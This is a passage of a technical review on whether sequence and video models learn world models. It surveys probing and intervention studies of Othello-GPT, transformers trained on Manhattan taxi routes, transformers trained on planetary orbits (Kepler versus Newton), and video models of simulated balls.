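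To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers edited its activity until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every legal move it missed and every illegal move it included. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 for its original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, they chose altered boards that no legal game can reach, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. No training game could have contained these boards, so this is strong evidence that the network computes legal moves from something like a board.

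### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that linear probes on the same network reach 99.6% accuracy when they classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), compared with about 75% when they classify them as black or white.

After Black's opening move it is White's turn, so the black discs count as "yours". One move later they count as "mine", even if they haven't changed colour. To recover the colour from this code, a probe has to combine it with whose turn it is, because "mine" means black before odd-numbered moves and white before even-numbered ones. A linear probe can't do that, so the earlier linear probes failed even though the network encoded the board in a simple form. The mine/yours and black/white codes contain the same information,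 and an Othello-playing program could use either.

The linear code also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding one fixed list of numbers to the network's activity at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves. Erasing a disc the same way gave 0.02 errors. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that the code has separate structure for the square and the disc's colour, so the readings for the 64 squares are related.

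A probe could score fairly well on Othello boards without any information about flips, because many discs keep their original colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a board on which no disc ever changes colour. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy, so the network does track the flips. The paper also tested the network after passes, which players must make when they have no legal move and which the list of moves doesn't record. The network's first choice was legal in 98.67% of these positions, compared with 99.94% overall. Some of its attention components follow the alternation of turns, which a pass disrupts, and this may explain the extra errors.

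### How the network works out the board

A simple program would start with the four central discs and update the board after each move. Othello-GPT represents which discs each move flips, and Nanda and colleagues showed that editing this information changes its predictions. But a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it cannot apply the updates one after another. From about the middle of the game, it also often finds all the legal moves in an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right. So at least some of its predictions don't depend on a complete board, although editing its representation of the board still changes them.

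In 2024, researchers looked for the circuits that compute the board and found rules tied to particular squares. When a player places a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's colour. The rule ignores the colours of the discs already there, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the result. The researchers' best guess was that the network adds up many independent heuristics like this one, but they could not rule out that it also uses a single compact procedure.

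They also studied how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. A move is legal if it completes at least one line of opposing discs with the player's own disc at the far end. The board has 1,036 possible lines of this kind, each with one to six opposing discs. The group found that about three quarters of these lines belonged to a small set that a single neuron detected almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which helps predict legal moves because corner squares are almost never legal early in the game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automates the search by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron, which expresses the neuron's behaviour as an explicit rule about the board.

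The neurons that detect lines are not obviously heuristics, because the 1,036 lines are the rule of the game written out for every square and direction. A network that detected all of them would apply the rule exactly. Some readers of the 2024 work made the related objection that an ordinary program that loops over the squares also performs a long series of local checks. If a parallel machine performed these checks all at once, they might look like unrelated rules. On this view, a set of checks counts as an algorithm if a short description generates all of them. The circuits found so far don't show whether Othello-GPT's checks meet this condition.

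The objection is weaker for rules like the one for A4, which give wrong results on some boards. But an eight-layer transformer may not be able to do much better than add up rules that are usually right and correct their errors in later layers. Which discs a move flips depends on the current colours, and these depend on all the earlier flips. Once a late layer has worked out a board, the network can't feed it back into an earlier layer to compute the next one. The shortcuts that let shallow transformers track small state machines are also impractical for a game with so many possible boards.

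### The board and the rules

The experiments give very good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it. It is less clear whether it implements the rules of the game, because a network can represent the board accurately and still compute it, or choose moves from it, in ways that sometimes fail.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, separated the board from the rules by training each transformer on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, only the two outermost discs in a captured line change colour. In another, captured discs disappear and a player can move next to any disc of their own. The same list of moves can be legal in two games but lead to different boards. The transformers represented the boards of both games in much the same way. Editing the board representation in one game with directions found in the other worked nearly as well as using the game's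 own directions. A separate mechanism in the middle layers determined which game's rules the network applied to an ambiguous list of moves, and editing that mechanism switched the rules.

In another test, Chawla and colleagues kept the rules and scrambled the names of the squares. The board codes for the original and scrambled versions had a similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical directions. After a single rotation of the whole space, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with about 0.68 for random directions. The code therefore reflects the structure of the game rather than the names of the squares.

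*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sorts illegal moves into three kinds: those on an occupied square, those that capture no opposing disc, and those that only the opponent could make. The total probability that Othello-GPT gave to illegal moves rose as the board filled, reaching 7.1% by move 58. The 0.01% error rate is far lower because it counts only the move the network ranks first. So the network follows the rules closely but not exactly.

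Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and also distinguish the three kinds of violation. Cao and colleagues then built a detector that needs no labelled examples and measures only how far the network's activity shifts from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, it scored the illegal one higher 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. All of this evidence is correlational. The researchers leave to later work a test of whether editing the activity would make the network break a particular rule.

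A network may also fail to make full use of a board that a probe can read from it accurately. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares three sets of moves for models trained on a board game: those legal on the true board, those legal on the board that a probe reads from the model, and those to which the model assigns a reasonable probability. The moves legal on the probed board matched those legal on the true board better than the model's own moves matched either set.

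*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the original experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Llama-2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. With 20,000 games, models without earlier language training had error rates between 24% and 38%. The amount of data mattered more than model design, and earlier language training often made the results worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, even the fully trained ones failed in about 3–6% of cases, whereas a program that kept a correct board would do about as well on the second move as on the first.

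Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could closely align the internal activity of different models. When they paired the same positions, the similarities on random games were between 74% and 93%. They regard this as stronger evidence for a learned board than probes provide. But the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games and still made many illegal moves. These models may all have encoded roughly which squares are close together, or how far the game had progressed, without encoding a correct board.

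### Does the network build on the board?

The inductive-bias probe of Vafa and colleagues fine-tunes a network on random labels for states, 0 or 1, and then checks which other inputs it treats alike. The researchers used 100 random labellings, with 100 labelled inputs for each. Two measures summarize the network's answers:

R-IB = probability of the same answer for two inputs in the same state

D-IB = 1 − probability of the same answer for two inputs in different states

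Suppose someone walks along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The moves "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2, so a network that relies on the position should always give them the same answer. Two different positions receive the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner would have a D-IB of 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

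For Othello, they used openings that contained the same ten moves in different orders. This matters because a network that registered only which squares had discs, and not their colours, could otherwise have done well. The scores for several types of network were:

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
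| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The first four networks had already learned to predict moves, and their top predictions were legal at least 99% of the time in both tasks. In the line task, scores were higher when there were fewer positions, and the transformer did worst, which fits its difficulty with state machines. In Othello, learning the game hardly changed how consistently the transformer treated two move sequences that led to the same board, and made it worse at distinguishing different boards.

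The Othello transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves. All five types of network that Vafa and colleagues tested showed a similar gap, in Othello and on the line. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards often had some discs wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of moves. Training on the next move does not immediately require a network to distinguish two boards with the same legal moves, although the difference may matter later in the game.

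These scores appear to conflict with the almost perfect probes of Othello-GPT, but part of the conflict may come from the test. If a network represents the board square by square, two boards that differ in only a few squares produce similar activity. After 100 examples, the network will tend to give them the same label, so its D-IB will be low even if it represents the board perfectly. This doesn't explain the low R-IB. A network that gives different answers for the same board reached by two sequences of moves must be relying partly on something other than the board, such as the order of the moves.

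Learning Othello did help the transformer with less arbitrary tasks. When the new task was to say which player had more discs, its accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 75.4% for the same transformer without earlier training. Networks with better scores on the inductive-bias probe also tended to do better on tasks like this. The pre-trained transformer therefore contained useful information about the board, even though it didn't treat the board as the natural unit for every new task. (The same paper applies the probe to planets and gravity, where the states are continuous.)

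### Taxi routes and an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a larger state machine, the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They computed routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training example listed the start, the destination and the turns, such as north or southeast. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if traffic changed the length of each street, and a third from random walks.

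All three transformers did very well on the usual tests. Their top-ranked turns were nearly always legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes between new pairs of points were valid. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe identified the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy.

However, a legal next turn is weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 high, until the board is full. A model that always gives the seven columns equal probability doesn't track the board, yet its next move is valid in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full. A better test comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about state machines. Two states differ if some sequence of moves is possible from one but not the other.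 That sequence may be long, so a test of single moves can miss the difference.

The researchers turned this into two tests. For *compression*, they took two routes that led to the same intersection with the same destination, and checked whether the transformer allowed the same continuations after both. For *distinction*, they took routes to different states and checked whether the transformer allowed the continuations that were possible from only one of them. A continuation counted as allowed if every turn in it had a probability above 1%. They also tested the transformers with detours, by sometimes replacing the chosen turn with the legal turn that the transformer ranked lowest:

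| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (share of true differences found) | Valid routes, 1% of turns forced | Valid routes, 10% forced | Valid routes, 75% forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 51% |

The transformers trained on efficient routes were extremely fragile. A forced detour can turn a driver away from the destination, which hardly ever happens on shortest routes but happens often in random walks. The random-walk transformer was also much larger than the shortest-route transformer and trained on far more data, 91 million routes against 2.9 million. But the transformer trained with traffic was equally large and had 31 million routes, and it did no better than the shortest-route transformer, so the variety of the routes more likely explains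 the difference.

The compression test is strict because Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and failed the pair if even one disagreed. Suppose each continuation has 40 turns and each turn has an independent 0.05% chance of falling below the threshold. About 45% of the pairs would then fail, even though the transformer's predictions for the two routes would be almost identical. When they checked only the next turn, the random-walk transformer scored 100%.

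They also tried to draw the map implied by the routes that each transformer produced. Their procedure used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. Even for the random-walk transformer, the map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers above other streets. As a control, the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the transformer's errors. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the transformer's map was incoherent, rather than a good map with occasional slips.

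In Othello, the same tests showed a large difference between networks trained on different sets of games, which probes and checks for legal moves had mostly missed. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, and 96–99% of its games stayed legal when the researchers forced some of its moves. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when the researchers replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones. Some of the low compression score may come from the data, because the order of moves can carry information about the players and their plans, but the illegal moves are still errors. Championship games show only what good players do, and the process behind them includes much more than the rules of Othello.

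### Looking inside the Manhattan transformer

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk transformer and reached a different conclusion about its map. They averaged the transformer's activity over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic direction for it. These directions identified the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

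The researchers also tested whether the transformer uses this information. They chose two intersections that were each one turn from the destination but required different turns. While the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the transformer's activity and added the other's. In 93% of 200 cases, the transformer then chose the correct turn for the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when they used the directions of random intersections.

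Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the transformer had learned how streets connect intersections. They inserted the direction that represents an intersection and gave the transformer a turn. The direction that grew most represented the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets tested, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. The transformer therefore has much of the rule for moving between states, as well as the states. It also has a kind of compass that represents which way the destination lies. Removing the compass left the turns legal but made distant destinations very hard to reach.

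Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to mistakes about the taxi's position. The transformer has to fit thousands of intersections into far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, another intersection's direction can become stronger, and the transformer then favours turns that are legal there. This happened mostly on long rides far from the destination. Training rides typically started 9 moves from their destination, while the routes used to draw the map started a median of 32 moves away. Even so, the transformer reached 81% of these destinations and made an illegal turn on only 8.5% of the rides.

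This account may explain why the control map looked so much better. Random errors in a list of turns are unrelated to the streets, but a transformer that confuses two intersections makes turns that would be right somewhere else. The compression test shows the same problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, they could read the same, correct intersection after both routes, and the mistakes came later, during the difficult continuations.

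Continually strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Both remained below 1, so a weak position signal is probably not the whole explanation. The random-walk transformer still fits Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model well, because simple functions can read its position and it uses that position to choose turns. It fails Vafa and colleagues' definition, which requires exactly the right set of possible routes. Even if a network's state closely matches that of the process that generated its data, its outputs can differ if it sometimes represents the wrong state.

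In the inner map, intersections with the same legal turns also tend to have similar directions, much as the networks in the inductive-bias experiments grouped boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues regarded this grouping as a sign that the networks had not learned the true state. The Manhattan transformer has both the grouping and an accurate map, and the grouping makes its mistakes less harmful. If the transformer confuses two intersections with the same legal turns, its next turn is still legal, and it can use its record of earlier positions to recover. The grouping appeared early in training, before the transformer could reliably tell individual intersections apart.

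The same defence does not apply to the transformers trained on efficient routes. Using the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify 99.6% of intersections in the transformer trained on random walks, but only 12.7% in the one trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained with traffic. The latter two did have a working representation of compass direction. That is enough to find most short routes if the taxi never leaves them, which is consistent with the collapse in their performance when the researchers forced detours.

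Changes to the training objective can also help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained transformers on shortest routes to predict several turns at once, which improved their compression scores. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer on random walks to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The transformer reached a compression score of 0.71, and the map drawn from its routes looked more like Manhattan. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two smaller transformers, this objective raised the share of streets that a probe could read correctly from 81.9% to 94.8%, but the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.56.

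## Planetary orbits

Unlike the state of an Othello game, a planet's state changes continuously, and astronomers could predict it accurately before anyone knew the law behind it. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets follow ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from the force of gravity. A network that predicts planets' positions well could have learned either the ellipses or the force, and several groups have tried to find out which.

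### Two ways to predict a planet

Kepler's solution describes the whole path. The planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and the line between them sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet speeds up near the sun. If the sun is at the origin, every point (x, y) on the ellipse satisfies

√(x² + y²) = p − ux − vy,

where the constants p, u and v determine the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse. Three observed positions are enough to find them. To predict the next position, one moves the planet along the ellipse until the line has swept out the right area.

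Newton's solution needs no ellipse. The sun, with mass M, accelerates the planet towards it by GM/|r|², where G is the gravitational constant, r is the planet's position and |r| its distance from the sun. After a short time Δt, the next position is approximately

2r − r_previous − Δt² · GM · r/|r|³.

Suppose GM = 1, Δt = 0.2 and the orbit is a circle of radius 1. The last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Without gravity, the planet would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is the true position to three decimal places. Kepler's solution gives the same point by moving the planet another 0.2 radians around the circle.

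For one planet and one sun, the two solutions produce the same outputs using different internal variables. One uses the constants of the ellipse, and the other uses the planet's current motion and the force on it. Given the sun's mass, either set of variables determines the other, but the relationship is not linear, so a linear probe may recover one set well and the other badly.

It is also not obvious which solution is the true process. In the best-known orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues describe their planets as Newtonian, but they computed the positions by solving Kepler's equation, A = E − e sin E. Here e measures how stretched the ellipse is, A is an angle that grows steadily with time, and E gives the planet's place on the ellipse. A program can solve this equation for any date without computing a force or any earlier position, so in a literal sense the process that generated the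 data was Kepler's.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion input items. Each sequence listed the positions of a star and up to ten planets at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU wide (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun). The transformer's predictions for held-out systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

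That figure is less impressive than it looks, because planets move little between observations. Predicting that a planet stays at its last position already removes about 99.8% of the squared error left by always guessing the average position on the orbit. The transformer's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than this simple rule's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

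The inductive-bias probe gave a very different result. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on small datasets whose labels were weighted sums of the Newtonian state variables (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The fine-tuned transformer often gave similar labels to systems in very different states and different labels to systems in similar states.

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces. For the eight planets of our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test on simulated systems, the transformer had to predict the strength of the force, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r². Symbolic regression on five samples of these predictions returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include the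 distance. As a control, the researchers gave the true masses and distances to a simple predictor that averaged the forces of the two most similar labelled cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

The control had an advantage because the transformer received only positions, and a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. The transformer therefore could not have inferred m₁, although the force is proportional to it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal their relative masses. The search then returned m₁/eʳ, which weakens with distance, as the Newtonian force does, but much faster. Between 1 and 10 AU it falls by a factor of about 8,000, while the Newtonian force falls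 by a factor of 100.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the transformer fails to follow Newton's law. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned transformer. If no short formula fits those predictions, the search may return a different bad formula each time.

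A smaller experiment also shows why failure on a new task is hard to interpret. The researchers gave three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's coordinates at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times, without telling them that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other times were poor, though Newton's law had surely appeared many times in their training text. A model can evidently fail to apply a law that is available to it.

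### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure, starting with the bins. The bins are arbitrary symbols, like the numbers in modular addition, so the network has to learn which ones are neighbours. In the transformer that Vafa's group had released, a linear probe could read the coordinates from the bins' embeddings with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. In smaller experiments on sine waves, ten times as many bins needed about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

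Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" because computing gravity requires knowing distances. That seems too strong, since the transformer predicted positions very precisely and so must have encoded the planets' locations better than this probe suggests, perhaps nonlinearly.

Using the coordinates themselves avoids the problem, but when the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues greatly reduced this buildup by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which forces the network to correct for errors in its input. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used coordinates predicted orbits better than networks that used bins, whatever the size of the training set.

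Even these networks did not favour Newton's solution until Liu and colleagues changed the context length, the number of past positions a network can see. With two positions, linear probes could read the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse's parameters with about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. They interpret this as a switch between a Newtonian and a Keplerian world model.

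If they are right, the network's solution need not follow the program that made its data. This group generated its orbits by computing the force and advancing the planet in small steps, yet the networks with the long context seemed to fit ellipses. The inductive bias that came with the context length mattered more than the program that generated the orbits.

The ellipse-fitting networks also made more accurate predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to greater resistance to noise. A curve fitted to 100 positions averages out many small errors, whereas Newton's step starts by doubling the latest position, which doubles any error in it. They suggest that a network with Newton's solution would do better on radically unfamiliar motion, but they present this as speculation and did not test it.

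Larger orbits alone would not give Newton's laws an advantage over Kepler's solution, which is correct for an ellipse of any size. The two would predict different motion only if the orbit stopped being elliptical, for instance if a second planet were heavy enough to disturb the first. In the essay *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), Ziming Liu compares the Keplerian networks to people who can tell where a ball will land without solving equations. He argues that a single narrow task leaves many world models equally good, and that more varied training could favour Newton's, since the geometric approach fails for chaotic motion.

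A context of two positions was enough here only because GM was always 1. If GM were 2, the planet at (1, 0) would move to (0.940, 0.199) instead of (0.980, 0.199), and a network could not predict which from the two earlier positions. In Vafa's main experiment the stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of the sun, so a network would have needed at least a third position to infer the strength of the star's gravity.

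The two-position network also cannot be using exactly the step worked out above if it predicts the most elongated orbits well. Some of these orbits are only 1 unit long and pass within 0.1 of the sun, where the acceleration is 100. A single step of 0.2 would shift the planet by 0.2² × 100 = 4 units, far outside its orbit. The program that generated the data avoided this by taking many smaller steps. Reading the force accurately from the network does not show whether the network does anything similar.

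### Fine-tuning against frozen probes

A reply to Vafa's paper puts the blame on its method. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe on one of the transformer's later layers, with the transformer frozen, meaning that its weights could not change. They compared the force predictions on 50 out-of-distribution test sets:

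| Method | Average error | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen transformer | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 81.5% | 0.05 |

The frozen transformer therefore contained much more accessible information about the force than its input did. Full fine-tuning changed the later layers most. Afterward, the neurons whose weights had changed most tracked speed and distance less well, though they still tracked mass. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned transformer's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, as if the sun repelled the planet.

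Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to narrow data. Every planet in our solar system orbits the same star, so a network can reduce its error on these few examples without keeping a law that works for other stars. The frozen probe also did poorly on the solar system. For Venus, the correlation was only about 0.4 and the error was above 50%. For Uranus, the correlation was about 0.8 but the error was about 70%, so the predicted force rose and fell at roughly the right times but was the wrong size.

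The paper also reports that the probe recovers the inverse-square law. Symbolic regression produced seven candidate formulas, and the one selected as best was 0.1/r² plus a sine term. Internò and colleagues treat the sine as residual noise. But at r = 10 the first term is 0.001, so even a small value of the sine would outweigh it. A simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), describes a force that grows with distance. The probe's correlations are better evidence than the formula.

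This reply shows that poor results after fine-tuning can come from the fine-tuning. But it explains the solar-system experiment better than it explains the five false laws, because those came from a transformer fine-tuned on thousands of systems with many different stars. The amount of data may also matter, since the paper lists 10,000 trajectories for training the linear probe, while the solar system provides only eight.

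In a later study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained similar transformers on 100,000 single-planet systems. Four versions predicted orbits fairly well, but linear probes on the frozen models recovered almost nothing about the planet's acceleration. The probes' squared error was about 0.99, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. They did nearly as badly on direction, with an average cosine of about 0.2 for the angle between the predicted and true directions, where 1 means perfect agreement.

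The error score may exaggerate the failure. For stars of equal mass, the acceleration at 0.3 AU is about 11,000 times as large as at 32 AU, so a few close orbits can dominate the total. The direction score doesn't have this weakness. Christou's transformers had much less training data than Vafa's and mostly used a different encoding of position, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that a network that forecasts orbits may or may not make the force easy to read, depending on details of training.

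Direction scores can also mislead, because a single fixed direction can score about as well as a model's separate answers. On one orbit, which Christou and colleagues chose after seeing the results, a transformer trained to report forces scored 0.373. Replacing all its answers with their average direction gave a score of 0.388.

### Whether a readable force is a used force

Newton's step can be rearranged. For a short time step, the acceleration is close to

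(r_previous − 2r + r_next)/Δt²,

which is a weighted sum of three positions. If a network's activity contains the last two positions and its prediction of the next one in linear form, a linear probe can therefore read the acceleration, regardless of how the network made the prediction. This includes a network that continues an ellipse. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's advice to check whether the output already contains the state applies directly here. The concern is greatest for Liu's two-position networks, which receive the coordinates themselves. Internò's control on the raw input doesn't remove it, because the next position isn't in the input.

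An intervention would be more informative. In the example with GM = 1, an experimenter could double the force that a probe reads at (1, 0). If the network uses that force to take Newton's step, its prediction should move from (0.980, 0.199) to (0.940, 0.199). If it continues an ellipse, changing the force should have little effect. Changing the ellipse's parameters should then move the planet onto another curve. Liu's and Internò's groups used probes but did not make these edits.

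*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) applies a test of this kind to a simpler system, a mass on a spring. It begins with a task in which a transformer must infer w from examples of y = wx and apply it to a new x. Some transformers encoded w linearly, some nonlinearly, and some did not detectably encode it. To test whether a network used w, the researchers measured the share of its internal activity that w explained and then intervened on that activity.

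For the spring, the same criteria gave evidence that transformers use a method called the matrix exponential, which multiplies the current position and velocity by one matrix to get their values at the next time. For example, if a frictionless mass takes 2π units of time to complete a cycle and starts at rest at x = 1, one multiplication gives its position 0.2 units later as 0.980 and its velocity as −0.199. The method gives exact answers without taking small steps or calculating a force separately. So even good causal evidence that a network uses a physical method need not be evidence that it follows the steps in a physics textbook.

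Christou and colleagues also tested whether training a network to report a physical quantity improves its forecasts. Their basic transformer had a mean squared error of 1.08 AU² over 128 future positions. Training it to report angular momentum as well reduced the error to 0.14 AU². Angular momentum stays constant along an orbit, which is why Kepler's equal-area law holds. Training it to report the force instead gave an average error of 4.88 AU² over three runs, but the runs varied too much to show that force training did harm, and a nearly identical variant reached 0.44 AU² in its only run. Still, the results give little reason to think that making the force available to a transformer leads it to use the force in its predictions.

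Some networks are designed to use a force, so the question hardly arises for them. Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained a graph neural network on 30 years of real trajectories of the sun, planets and major moons, and then used symbolic regression to recover Newton's law of gravitation. In such a network, each body is a node, and the network computes a vector, called a message, for each pair of bodies. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) explains that these messages can serve as forces, so researchers can turn them into a readable formula.

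As Vafa and colleagues point out, Lemos's group built Newton's laws of motion into the network. The design required forces to determine accelerations, so training had to find only how the force depends on the masses and the distance. The network did recover that part of the process from data. This result is compatible with Vafa's negative one, since nothing in a transformer's design makes it divide its computation into forces and the accelerations they cause.

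### Unfamiliar orbits and forces

A network that had fully learned either Kepler's or Newton's solution should cope with some simple changes. Both solutions work equally well for rotated orbits and mirror images. If the planets don't pull on one another, both also work for any number of planets, one at a time. Christou and colleagues tried these changes on two kinds of transformer. The "relative" kind predicts how a planet moves relative to its star. The "pairwise" kind also has a component that suggests a movement based on the distances and relative motions of the bodies. The table gives the square root of the mean squared error, in AU:

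| Test systems | Relative | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Rotated by 45° | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Mirror image | 1.16 | 1.31 |
| Four planets | 10.2 | 224 |

Rotation barely changed the errors, but reflection made them several times larger. The transformers therefore learned something narrower than either solution, or applied it unreliably. With four planets, repeating the last known positions worked better than both transformers.

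The failure with four planets is less informative about gravity. The planets in this test did not affect one another, and each still followed an ordinary ellipse. But the transformers had never seen more than one planet in a sequence, so they may have failed to match positions to planets. The pairwise component also sums contributions from all other bodies, including planets that should have had no effect. When Christou and colleagues had a network forecast each planet separately, the extra planets no longer disrupted the forecasts.

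They also fine-tuned transformers to predict the forces on planets orbiting a star of one solar mass, then tested them without further training on a star twice as heavy. Doubling the star's mass doubles the force at a given position but does not change its direction. The basic transformer's direction score still fell from 0.34 to 0.27, and the best version's fell from 0.54 to 0.41. The planets move faster around the heavier star, so the transformers seem to have estimated direction partly from features of the motion that are irrelevant to the force's direction.

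None of these tests changes the form of the force. *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) comes closer. It trained networks on five-body systems in which only one type of force acted at a time (gravity, drag, a magnetic force or springs), then tested them on systems of three to five bodies that combined several forces. Since forces at a given moment add, a network that had learned each one separately could get the right acceleration by adding its predictions for each. Several networks that were accurate on single forces did badly on the mixtures. The paper's own design, the vector network, lost the least accuracy. Every force in the mixtures had appeared in training, so this result does not show that a network could predict motion under a law it had never encountered.

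## Falling, colliding and swinging objects in generated video

The orbit networks received each planet's position as numbers or symbols. A video model has to infer positions from images, and its predictions are also images. Most current video models use diffusion. They start from random noise and gradually remove it until a clip appears, usually working on all frames together. One network compresses the video, and a transformer removes the noise from the compressed version. Given one or more opening frames, the model generates the rest. Many researchers hope to use such models as simulators, for example to train robots. To be useful for this, the models would have to make objects fall, bounce and swing correctly in situations absent from the training videos.

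### Balls in a two-dimensional simulator

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained video models from scratch on videos of simulated balls. In one task, a ball moved sideways at constant speed. In another, two balls collided without losing energy. In the third, a ball moving sideways fell under gravity. The balls had radii between 0.7 and 1.5 units and speeds between 1 and 4. Each model saw three frames, enough to work out the speeds, and generated the other 29. They then measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames.

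A ball at constant speed follows a very simple rule, moving the same distance in every frame. With three million training videos, a model with 310 million weights had an average speed error of 0.012 on new videos from the training range. This is almost perfect, since the measuring method gives an error of 0.010 even on true videos. When the radius, the speed or both lay outside the training range, the error was 0.427. Larger training sets did not reliably help. A medium-sized model's error outside the training range was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million. Video compression does not explain these errors, since compressing and restoring true videos barely changed the measured speeds.

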